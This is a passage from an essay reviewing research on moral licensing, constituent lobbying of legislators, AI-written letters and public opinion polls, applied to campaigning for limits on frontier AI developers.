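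Announcing the cancellation to friends more closely resembles the experiments in which participants were observed. If reputation is the cause, the licence should apply mainly in front of the people who saw the good deed, which is why Rotella and colleagues advise experimenters to keep the same observers throughout. The announcement might then make someone less eager to join those same friends at a protest, but it should have little effect on a private call to a legislator. It would be better for the friends to ask what the person will do next than for the person to keep the cancellation secret, since a cancellation that nobody hears about cannot influence anybody.

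### Energy saving and the carbon tax

Experiments on climate policy come closer to the question, because they test whether personal action lowers support for government action. The most influential took place in Japan, where a campaign called setsuden ("power saving") asked people to turn down air conditioners, switch off lights and unplug appliances after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. About four years later, the political scientist Seth Werfel surveyed some 12,000 people. According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, half of them read about the campaign and ticked off the steps they had taken. The others read about it without a checklist or read nothing about it. Werfel then asked everyone whether they would support a higher tax on carbon emissions.

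People who had filled in the checklist were about 13 percent less likely to support the tax. They also ranked energy and the environment lower among national priorities. As Kubota (2017) reports in *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts*, Werfel later sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time. Those who ticked the most boxes turned most strongly against government action.

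In follow-up surveys, a checklist with one very easy action on it made no significant difference to support for the tax, which fits the idea that people have to feel they have done a lot. But people who ticked a box agreeing that recycling was important were 15 percent less likely to support the tax, which does not fit that idea, because agreeing with a statement is not an action. Werfel also tested whether feeling morally good about themselves turned people against the tax, but the result was inconclusive. Susan Clayton, a conservation psychologist who was not involved, suggests that people want to do their fair share and no more, because they do not want others to free-ride on their efforts.

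Both halves of the sample in Werfel's experiment had lived through the same campaign, and the checklist reminded one half of what they had done to save energy. The experiment did not vary whether people saved energy, so it shows only how thinking about their own contribution affects their answers to a policy question asked just afterward. That is a concern for anyone designing a leaflet, but it does not show that saving energy makes people oppose a tax.

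*Landcare Research's Crowding out* found a similar effect from a different kind of reminder. Researchers surveyed 1,846 New Zealanders who described themselves as owners of "lifestyle blocks" (small rural properties). Some of them first read about how much individual efforts to save energy and reduce waste matter for the climate. This text lowered support for climate policy more than it lowered support for policy to protect native species.

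In 2019, before his essay with Nick Chater argued that small measures in general crowd out larger ones, George Loewenstein and two colleagues tested the idea in six experiments. They studied a nudge, an opt-out green electricity plan like the Swiss one, which is a small policy rather than a personal action. In the first experiment, 70 percent of participants supported a carbon tax when it was the only option, but only 55 percent did when they could also choose the nudge.

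To test whether people simply dislike adopting two policies at once, another of the experiments offered some participants an unrelated nudge, which enrolled workers in a pension plan. Support for the carbon tax stayed at 44 percent with this nudge on offer, but fell from 45 percent to 26 percent with the green nudge. The effect also appeared among people with policy expertise. Among 641 graduates of a school of public policy, over half of whom had held posts with influence on policy, 76 percent supported the tax when asked about it first, and 59 percent did when asked about the nudge first.

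The last experiment found two ways to keep the nudge from reducing support for the tax. Support for the tax was 70 percent when the tax came first and 60 percent when the nudge came first. But when the nudge came first with a statement that it would reduce emissions only slightly, support for the tax was 72 percent. Explaining that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes worked equally well, at 73 percent. Neither statement made the nudge less popular. People seem to have backed away from the tax partly because they hoped a painless measure would be enough, and telling them how little the nudge would reduce emissions was enough to correct this.

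### When reminders help

Sparkman and colleagues investigated when Werfel's result would hold. They recruited 3,373 Americans online and split them into three groups. One group ticked which of 13 common energy-saving habits they had. A second did the same and then wrote a sentence or two on how these habits related to their values. The third did neither. Everyone then gave an opinion on a carbon tax of $50 a tonne in their own state. Half of each group read a description that emphasised what individuals would pay, around $60 a month for the average consumer, and the other half read one that emphasised what industries such as cement would pay.

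Thinking about one's own habits lowered support for the tax only when individuals would bear the cost and nothing had linked the habits to people's values. Sparkman and colleagues think these people see the tax as unfair because they already do a lot. Writing about values raised support instead. Werfel's checklist resembled the combination that lowered support, since it listed concrete actions without asking people what those actions meant to them.

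Three American surveys, with between 1,037 and 2,461 participants each, suggest why the results are so often near zero. The Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior* reports that reminding people of their past efforts strengthened both their feeling that they had done enough and their view of themselves as environmentalists. Both rival predictions were therefore right about people's psychology, but the two feelings push in opposite directions. The reminders did not reduce willingness to take collective action. They raised support for a carbon tax on companies and did not change support for one on individuals.

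In a newer experiment, described in Stanford University's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* (2025), people learned which changes in their own lives cut the most emissions, such as taking one less transatlantic flight or deciding against a dog. They became more willing to make such changes but less willing to commit to collective action by voting or joining demonstrations. This happened when the lesson covered only personal behaviour, most likely because that implied personal behaviour is what counts. The experiment measured stated commitments rather than actual voting or protesting. The underlying paper, *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors*, notes that most research of this type measures only immediate effects, and there are signs that these fade quickly.

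In *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, Raimi (2021) recommends presenting small acts as steps towards a larger goal. Sparkman and colleagues' results support this advice. So does the remedy that Loewenstein and his colleagues found, since people who know how little a step achieves can see that more is needed.

### Four years of the same people

All of these experiments last minutes, and most of them change what people think about rather than what they do. A panel study, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly over several years, has neither limitation. Omid Ghasemi, Ben Newell and their colleagues used Australia's National Climate Action Survey to follow almost 2,800 people between 2021 and 2024. According to Anthropocene's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?* (2026), the survey covered personal actions such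 as recycling, cycling to work and eating a greener diet, collective actions such as signing petitions and attending demonstrations, and views on policies such as electric vehicle mandates and net-zero targets.

People who took more personal action on climate also took more collective action and supported climate policy more. That could be because some people care more about the climate than others, so the researchers also looked at changes within the same person. When someone took more personal actions in one year, they were neither more nor less likely to take collective action or support climate policy in the next. No effect built up over several years either.

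The researchers also checked the ways licensing might work. Lyne (2026), in *Recycling isn't a distraction, but it won't stop climate change either*, quotes Ghasemi as saying they found no sign that people held back because they felt they had done enough, overrated their own efforts or worried less. Collective action and policy support declined slightly over the four years, but personal habits stayed about the same, so crowding out is unlikely to be the cause. Ghasemi suspects the rising cost of living is responsible.

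The panel relied on people's reports of their own behaviour, and nobody assigned them at random to recycle more. Someone who had a baby and moved house in the same year could change both their habits and their politics for reasons unrelated to spillover. A yearly survey would also miss a dip that lasts a week.

Even so, the panel and the Japanese experiment are compatible, because a reminder can lower support for a tax a few minutes later and have no effect a year later. A brief effect would still matter just before a vote, so a carbon tax campaign would be unwise to praise people for using efficient light bulbs the day before a referendum. But the stronger claim that years of small personal efforts make people less willing to act politically has failed its most direct test, as has the hope that such efforts turn people into activists.

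### What carries over to AI

None of these experiments was about AI, so we can only infer what they imply for it. They are fairly reassuring about policy support. Personal effort lowered support for the carbon tax when people expected to pay it themselves, but not when the tax fell on industry. Limits on frontier AI developers would likewise fall mainly on a few companies. Personal effort could still lower support for these limits if opponents persuaded people that they would lose something they value, such as cheap AI tools or jobs.

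The effect on effort is harder to judge. Most of the climate experiments measured opinions, which take no effort to express, while a campaign needs people to make calls and attend meetings. The foot-in-the-door experiments measured whether people complied with real requests, and their results support starting a campaign with something easy. But the effect depends on somebody making a second request, and a person who cancels a subscription after reading an article may never receive one.

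The results on green nudges apply more closely to AI legislation than to personal conduct. A law that only required companies to publish safety reports might lower support for binding limits if people thought it solved the problem. The experiments suggest that campaigners could support such a law without this effect if they said plainly how little it would do.

For a small action with little direct effect, spillover can matter more than the action itself. The full effect is

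effect of the small action + change in P(large action) × effect of the large action.

Suppose again that cancelling a subscription lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 20 billion, and that joining a campaign lowers it by an average of one in 100 million, or 200 times as much. If cancelling makes a person half a percentage point less likely to join, the loss wipes out the gain from cancelling, and if it makes them half a point more likely, the benefit doubles.

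Researchers would struggle to detect a change of this size. If 10 percent of people would otherwise join, they would need about 56,000 people in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 9.5 percent. Together, the two groups would be about five times as large as all the experiments that Rotella and colleagues combined. The existing evidence makes a large loss of activists unlikely, but it cannot show whether cancelling does any good once its spillover is included.

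Someone who wants to take both a small action and a larger one can avoid displacement by taking the larger one first, such as calling a legislator before cancelling a subscription. In Loewenstein's experiments, considering the carbon tax first did not reduce support for the nudge, which stayed at about 86 percent in either order.

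## Field experiments: what messages from constituents do to lawmakers

Voting records alone can't show whether messages from constituents influence legislators, because campaigns target lawmakers they think they can win over, and many people write to politicians who already agree with them. A few political scientists have avoided this problem by working with real campaigns and randomly choosing which legislators the campaign would contact.

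### Calls in Michigan, emails in New Hampshire

In 2011 a coalition of health groups campaigned for a bill that would require Michigan's public schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) describes an experiment that Bergan and Rick Cole ran within that campaign. They randomly set a target of 0, 22, 33 or 65 phone calls for each legislator. A consulting firm called constituents, read them a short description of the bill and asked if they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm connected those who agreed directly to the legislator's office.

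Legislators assigned to get calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than the rest. The number of calls made no detectable difference. Bergan's explanation is that state legislators seldom hear from anyone about most bills, so a few calls may be enough. The effect looked similar across parties and across safe and competitive districts, although an experiment this small could easily miss differences.

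Bergan had earlier tested emails in New Hampshire. *Writing Your Representatives*, an Effective Altruism Forum post reviewing this research, reports that legislators in that experiment received about three emails each and were 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. That is a large effect for three emails, but a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people. Better Democracy NZ's *Does grassroots lobbying work?* (2009) reprints Bergan's conclusion, which calls the effect "substantial".

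Both results were statistically significant, but a legislature is a small sample. Suppose 150 legislators are split evenly between calls and no calls, and 80 percent would support the bill anyway. The margin of error on the difference between the two halves is then

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 × (1/75 + 1/75)) ≈ 0.13,

or 13 percentage points either way. Researchers can narrow this by allowing for party and similar factors, but small experiments still tend to reach significance only when they overshoot, as they did in the research on moral licensing. The true effects in Michigan and New Hampshire are probably smaller than 12 and 20 points.

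A third experiment, *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson, 2011), gave legislators information instead of requests. It surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals before a special session in 2008, then sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote the way their constituents wanted. This information can move votes in either direction, so it helps a campaign only where most constituents already agree with the campaign, as they may on AI.

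### Lobbyists who changed nothing

Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four experiments with lobbyists in two unnamed states and found no effect in any of them. The lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators research on pending bills or budget items. The researchers then counted how many legislators co-sponsored the bills or, in three of the experiments, tweeted their support.

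| Legislators | Who lobbied | Support without lobbying | Support with lobbying | Estimated effect in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81, Southern state, 2016 | Citizen advocate, in person | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| 210, Northern state, 2016 | A college's lobbyist, by email | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| 206, Northern state, 2017 | The same lobbyist, by email and post | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
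| 196, Northern state, 2018 | Head of a trade association, by email | 0% | 0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

The estimates in the last column allow for the fact that some bills were more popular than others.

The citizen advocate is the closest of the four to an ordinary individual, though he was unusually well connected. He was a disabled veteran who had interned for a state senator and interviewed legislators on a public-access television show he hosted. He met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list to discuss bills that would benefit veterans. The 95 percent interval for his effect runs from about −5 to +3 points, which excludes an effect close to the one in Michigan.

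An employee of the legislature gave the same briefings to other legislators, and 26.7 percent of them supported the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than advocates. But the employee happened to be assigned some of the most popular bills, and after adjusting for that, the effect was 4 points with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could be zero. An experiment with the same employee a year earlier, in which the briefings raised co-sponsorship by about 5 points, is better evidence for their conclusion.

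These results conflict with Bergan's less than they seem to, because the lobbyists explained what a bill would do, while the callers in Michigan told legislators what voters wanted. An unpublished experiment by Alan Yan, which Camp and colleagues cite, compared the two kinds of messenger directly. A call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

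The outcome measures also differ. Every legislator has to vote on a bill that reaches the floor, but hardly any will tweet about a budget item. In two of the four experiments, the lobbyist also emailed the control group to ask for a tweet, so the comparison measures only the effect of adding the research report. Lobbyists do sometimes succeed. *Social Lobbying*, a field experiment with a lobbying firm, found that legislators more often backed the firm's position in public after meetings outside the office.

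Camp and colleagues argue that party leaders, donors, journalists, lobbyists and constituents cannot all have large, independent effects on the same vote. Legislators must therefore ignore most of the people who contact them, so an effect of 20 points from three emails can't be typical. The same doubt applies to Bergan's results.

### When a message is likely to matter

Bergan expects smaller effects on bills that are well known or divide the parties. School bullying was not a prominent issue, and the parties had no clear positions on it. The North American Free Trade Agreement, by contrast, was the subject of a long public fight before Congress voted on it in November 1993. Lee, Pomirchy and Schonfeld, in *Does the U.S. Congress Respond to Public Opinion on Trade?*, tracked members' positions in the months before the vote and found no sign that they shifted with opinion in their constituencies.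 They suspect that interest groups mattered more. The study was not an experiment, and it examined district opinion rather than messages from constituents, but it suggests that constituents may have less influence on contested national bills.

The level of government matters partly because of the volume of mail. A member of Congress received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, so three emails would have gone unnoticed. Party discipline matters because a legislator who expects to be punished for defying the party needs a strong reason to do so.

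Legislators who have already made up their minds also dilute the average. If a campaign sways only undecided legislators, then

average effect = share of legislators who are undecided × effect on the undecided.

If a third of Michigan's legislators were undecided and the messages affected only them, an average effect of 12 points means an effect of 36 points on that third. A writer who can identify the undecided legislators would therefore have about three times the effect of one who picks a legislator at random.

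A law to restrain frontier developers would probably be well known and fiercely contested, with rich companies opposing it. None of the experiments tested a bill like that. Some observational research suggests that money is not always decisive. Cohen and Struthers, in *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, studied Californian climate policy from 2001 to 2020 and found that groups with few resources could be effective even when others lobbied. *Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) estimates that lobbying has only modest effects on votes in Congress, and finds that conservative groups tend to lobby legislators whose districts are already conservative. Neither study covers an industry spending on the scale of today's AI companies.

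The experiments also measured votes, and winning a vote achieves only part of a campaigner's goal. An anti-bullying policy can work in Michigan whatever Ohio does, but a state law on AI may do little if the most dangerous work happens in another state or country.

Another difference is that the campaigns in Michigan and New Hampshire asked for a vote on a particular bill. When *Writing Your Representatives* surveyed the options for AI, the form letter from the campaign group ControlAI expressed general concern about extinction and mentioned no bill, so a legislator could agree with it and do nothing.

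### Inside the office

Legislators rarely read their own mail, so their staff decide what to do with it. For *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues interviewed 18 senior congressional aides about this process. Offices log calls, emails and letters in a database, label them by topic and position, and often screen out those from non-constituents. Before a vote, staff look up how many constituents wrote on each side. They seldom commission polls on policy, and Henderson and colleagues cite research suggesting that staff take little interest in polls even when they are available, so it is doubtful that the New Mexico result would carry over to Congress.

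In a survey experiment, Henderson and colleagues asked senior aides to imagine that letters had arrived about a bill. They randomly varied the number of letters and whether the wording was similar. The aides rated on a four-point scale how likely they would be to mention the letters to their boss and how much weight they would give the letters in their advice.

| Imaginary letters | Likelihood of mentioning them | Weight in advice |
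|---|---|---|
| 2 letters | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 20 letters | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 200 letters | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Similar wording | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Different wording | 3.1 | 2.8 |

Going from 2 letters to 20 clearly raised both ratings. Going from 20 to 200 added little, and the difference in weight could easily be due to chance. This fits the Michigan result, where 65 calls did no better than 22. But only about 100 aides took part, and they were predicting their own behaviour.

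Form letters also fare worse for practical reasons. In the House of Representatives, mass mailings from advocacy groups arrive through a separate channel, which makes them easy to set aside. One chief of staff recalled replying to a constituent who then denied having written, apparently because they had forgotten signing a form email. A 2011 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, found a similar ranking. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, senior staff ranked visits first, followed by personal messages, lobbyists and form messages, though most gave even form messages some influence. Email, post and phone calls ranked about equally. Staff have an incentive to say that voters matter more than lobbyists, so the gap between personal and form messages is more believable than the low rank of lobbyists.

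A large pile of mail used to show legislators that many people cared enough to make an effort. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* points out that ten thousand emails now cost a group about as much to produce as one hundred. As a result, legislators tend to disregard mass mail, according to the Public Affairs Council's summary of the argument, *High-Volume Messaging ‘No Longer Works’*.

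Staff who rely on whoever contacts them can get public opinion badly wrong. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) surveyed 101 senior aides in August 2016 and compared their guesses about their constituents' opinions with estimates from large opinion surveys. It found that 78 percent of the aides underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions, and 91 percent underestimated support for background checks on gun sales. Aides whose bosses faced close elections were generally no more accurate. Aides who had more contact with businesses and conservative groups than with citizens' groups were less accurate.

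This gives people who want AI regulation a reason to write, since an aide who underestimates support for it may not have heard from supporters. But in an experiment within the survey, aides considered letters from employees of a large local company more representative of the constituency than letters from ordinary constituents. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also estimate that about 45 percent of aides had changed their opinion of a bill after a group donated to their boss's campaign.

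Donors also find it easier to get meetings. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had given to campaigns. The group told only a randomly chosen subset of the offices that these people were donors. Senior officials at those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those at the other offices. The donors were not rich or famous, so even modest donations seem to improve access.

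Someone without money can still be heard through a group. Almost no constituents write about most bills, and Henderson and colleagues found that staff then ask organised groups for their views. District staff also attend meetings of local associations. Joining a group that an office already consults may do more than writing alone, although no experiment has compared the two.

### Letters that AI writes

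AI can write personal-looking letters at almost no cost. The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* describes an experiment in which Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,000 emails on six issues to more than 7,000 state legislators. Undergraduates wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote the rest. Kreps and Kriner treated a reply as a sign that the legislator believed the email came from a real constituent. According to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, legislators replied to both kinds of email at almost the same rate on gun control and health, and replied more often to GPT-3's emails on education. However, a reply doesn't show that an email affected a legislator's vote, and legislators had little reason to suspect AI at the time.

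In November 2026, EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* relayed a Guardian report that about half the emails to one Labour MP's office involved AI in some way. Better prose may not make such emails more effective. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that after the platform offered its users an AI writing tool, petitions were better written and more persuasive in the opinion of human raters, but did not achieve more.

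Neither study measured how much staff discount a letter they suspect AI wrote. If they treat it like a form letter, the discount in Henderson's experiment is a reasonable guess, and it would also apply to letters that people wrote themselves but that look machine-made. Including facts that only a local person would know should help, as should calling or visiting.

### What one letter might achieve

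Suppose someone writes a personal letter to a state legislator who is undecided about a bill to restrain frontier developers. The letter produces the law only if it changes the legislator's vote, that vote decides the result in the chamber, and the other chamber and the governor also agree:

P(letter produces the law) = P(vote changes) × P(vote is decisive) × P(the others agree).

Halving the Michigan result to 6 points allows for overestimation and a more contested bill. If a third of legislators are undecided and the whole effect falls on them, it is 18 points each, or roughly 1 point for each of about 20 messages. A letter therefore has about a 1 percent chance of changing an undecided legislator's vote. If the other members' votes are equally likely to produce any of 50 totals, and one of those leaves the bill a single vote short, the legislator's vote is decisive 2 percent of the time.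 Assuming a 50 percent chance that the other chamber and the governor agree, the letter has a 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 in 10,000, chance of producing the law.

If the law would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, the letter lowers it by one in 100 million. That is ten times the effect of a swing-state vote between presidential candidates for whom the chance of catastrophe differs by a full percentage point. The letter has a larger effect because only a few dozen legislators decide on the law, while millions of voters decide an election.

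All of these inputs are guesses, and the answer changes enormously with them.

| Assumption | Obscure bill, few letters | Middle case | Contested bill, full inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the chance of a yes vote | 5 points | 1 point | 0.05 points |
| Chance that the vote is decisive | 5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the others agree | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance that the letter produces the law | 1 in 570 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 million |
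| Reduction in catastrophe risk | 1 in 5.7 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 20 billion |

In the last column, the letter is worth no more than the cancelled chatbot subscription in the earlier example. Like a vote, the letter does harm if it supports a policy that turns out to raise the risk.

*Writing Your Representatives* uses a more detailed model to estimate that changing the outcome of one vote takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature, with a 90 percent range from 6,200 to 130,000, and about 2.2 million in Congress. The middle case gives a figure similar to the Michigan estimate for a writer who picks a legislator at random, about 1 in 15,000 before accounting for the other chamber and the governor. Both calculations start from Bergan's experiments, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The post also cautions that its model applies only to campaigns of normal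 size, so a campaign can't count on passing a law by sending 2.2 million emails.

An average over 20 letters can mislead because the letters may have very unequal effects. If the number of messages makes no difference, the first letter has the whole 18-point effect and the other 19 have none. Someone who joins a campaign that has already sent a legislator many messages probably adds very little, and would do better to write to an undecided legislator whom the campaign has missed.

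Letters work best on obscure bills, and bills that would restrain a frontier developer are seldom obscure. But an important bill can have obscure parts, such as a committee's choice between two definitions or an amendment that removes the penalties. Few constituents write about those, and Camp and colleagues suspect that outsiders have more influence while such details are being settled than when a finished bill is heading to the floor.

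## Opinion studies: whether talking to other people changes views and priorities

A letter reaches one legislator's office, but legislators also care about what the rest of their voters think. Talking to other people might change their opinion (the side they take), the issue's salience (how important it is to them compared with other issues), or their behaviour (for instance, by getting them to write a letter of their own). Any of these can happen without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

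### What people want and what they vote on

Wiblin cites an Associated Press poll to support the claim that large majorities want more careful AI development. Ortutay and Sanders reported the poll in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Of 2,140 American adults surveyed in late September 2026, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Wiblin also cites the poll as evidence about Europe and Australia, which it did not cover, but YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar mood in Britain.

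Other polls asked different questions and got similar results. In Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 55 percent of respondents thought slowing AI down would be good and 13 percent thought it would be bad. In the same poll, 73 percent cared more about developing AI safely than about staying ahead of other countries, while 23 percent cared more about staying ahead. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted companies to slow down.

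These people have different fears about AI. Quinnipiac found that 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but only 38 percent were very concerned. More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent). A truck driver who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders worried most about losing his job. A general call for caution can appeal to all of them, but a bill that addresses only loss of control over AI might not.

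Most of this support predates the surge of attention in September 2026, which followed a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic. In December 2025, Balara (2025) reported a Fox News survey in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China. In May 2026, 71 percent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too fast.

The evidence of a rise since then is mixed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported growing concern in September, but Quinnipiac found little change since March in how many people expected AI to do them more harm than good. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who saw AI as having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August poll was about the same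 size, the margin of error on the change is nearly four points, so the rise could be chance.

The growing gap between liberals and conservatives is a clearer change. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives had this worry in 2023, compared with 61 and 44 percent, respectively, by September 2026. Majorities of both parties still think AI is moving too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans held this view in the Associated Press poll. If the gap keeps growing, people may start to judge an argument about AI by which party they associate it with, as many Americans do with climate change.

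Salience is much lower than support. In another Associated Press poll, from October 2026, 35 percent of adults counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The figures were 85 percent for the economy, 84 percent for the cost of living, 69 percent for health care and 64 percent for the war with Iran. People could count several issues as important, so the share who put AI first must be lower still. Sanders and Catalini's *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress* (2026) found that voters of both parties wanted the next Congress to concentrate on living costs and ending the war.

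Fearing AI does not necessarily make it a voting priority. In a Chapman University survey described in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of not having enough money for the future. Yet the cost of living dominates their voting priorities. Because voters rank issues against each other, AI can also worry them more without moving up the list. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) shows how strong the competition from inflation is. Voters who care most about AI also have no obvious party to reward, since Labow reports that 39 percent trust neither party to handle it well, while the rest divide almost evenly between the two.

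Climate change shows how long an issue can stay in this position. Public concern did not rise steadily over 25 years of campaigning and conversation. Hertsgaard (2025), in *Americans Are Concerned About Climate Change*, cites polling in which 40 percent of Americans were greatly worried about it, the same share as in 2000. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* puts the share at 25 percent in 2011 and 46 percent in 2020.

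### Mistaken beliefs about other people

People may keep quiet about a view because they think few others share it. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others reject it. A conversation can then help even without a new argument, because the listener learns that someone they know agrees.

The best evidence that such mistakes are common comes from research on climate change. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. About 69 percent were willing to give 1 percent of their income to fight global warming, but on average people guessed that only 43 percent of their compatriots were. *Americans experience a false social reality* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022)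 reports a gap of similar size in the United States, where between 66 and 80 percent of people supported major climate policies but the average guess was between 37 and 43 percent.

Correcting the mistake has had modest effects. Fang and Innocenti (2024), in *Increasing the acceptability of carbon taxation*, randomly assigned 2,688 Americans to four groups, each shown different videos. One group watched a report that 69 percent of American adults favoured making the country carbon neutral by 2050. Another watched an explanation of how a carbon tax works and how the government could return the revenue to households as equal payments. A third group watched both, and a control group watched something unrelated.

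In the control group, 63 percent supported the tax. The videos raised support by about five percentage points, whichever people watched. Watching both also cut strong opposition by about four points, or a fifth. But viewers gave no more money than the control group to an organisation that campaigns for carbon taxes, although a panel of academic experts had predicted that they would. An earlier American experiment by Andre and his colleagues found that correcting people's beliefs did raise climate donations, so the evidence on giving is mixed.

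Fang and Innocenti surveyed more than 80 percent of the participants again four to six months later, disguising the survey so that few would connect it with the first. The gap in support had mostly gone, because the control group had caught up while the viewers largely kept their new opinion. The videos had apparently won over people who would have changed their minds within a few months anyway. Gaining a few months of support matters little for a tax that may take a decade to pass, but it could matter more for AI if a legislature is about to vote or a developer is about to train a dangerous model.

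Strong opposition did stay about five points lower among people who had seen both videos, and the difference was mainly among Republicans and Independents. Politicians sometimes drop a popular policy because a minority strongly opposes it, so this may matter more than the gain in support that was lost. The order of the videos also helped, because people who had first learned that most Americans wanted climate action were less likely to think the video about the tax was politically biased. Someone talking to a sceptical relative about AI could likewise begin by saying that most Republicans and most Democrats think AI is moving too fast, and leave the details of a bill for later.

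All of this depends on people underestimating their neighbours' concern about AI, as they do with climate change, and they may not. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent said they had followed news of AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, so many people may already know that the worry is widespread. If someone had guessed that 80 percent of Americans agree with them, telling them the figure is 64 percent would have the wrong effect, because their view would seem less common than they had thought.

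### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) comes closest to testing whether talking about extinction risk changes people's views. It compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after a public lecture in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions.

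The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent. This makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people did not change their answer.

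Those who knew least moved most.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern is plausible, since newcomers have more to learn, but it is based on very few people. The audience had also chosen to attend an evening event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their estimate of the risk was already ten times the 5 percent median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. About 180 people attended. Of the 129 who answered the first survey, 40 did not answer the second. If people who were unimpressed were more likely to skip the second survey, the real change was smaller than the measured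 one.

The study also had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same question again with the speaker still in the room. Anonymous polling reduces the pressure to agree with the speaker but doesn't remove it. Nobody polled the audience again weeks later.

The event did not measure how highly participants ranked AI among other issues. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" rose from 93 to 96 percent, and strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 percent, but people can agree with that statement without giving up any other priority. In a 2023 national poll with the same wording, 70 percent of voters agreed, twice the share who counted AI among their most important voting issues three years later.

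### Agreeing and acting

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured opinions and behaviour in the same experiments, with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked with an AI model for about seven minutes. The model was instructed to persuade some of them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and it talked with the others about something neutral. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter a name and email address.

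The persuasive conversations raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Their effects on donations were smaller. In the second experiment, for example, the conversations made participants 6.1 points more likely to direct their charity earnings to the group behind the petition.

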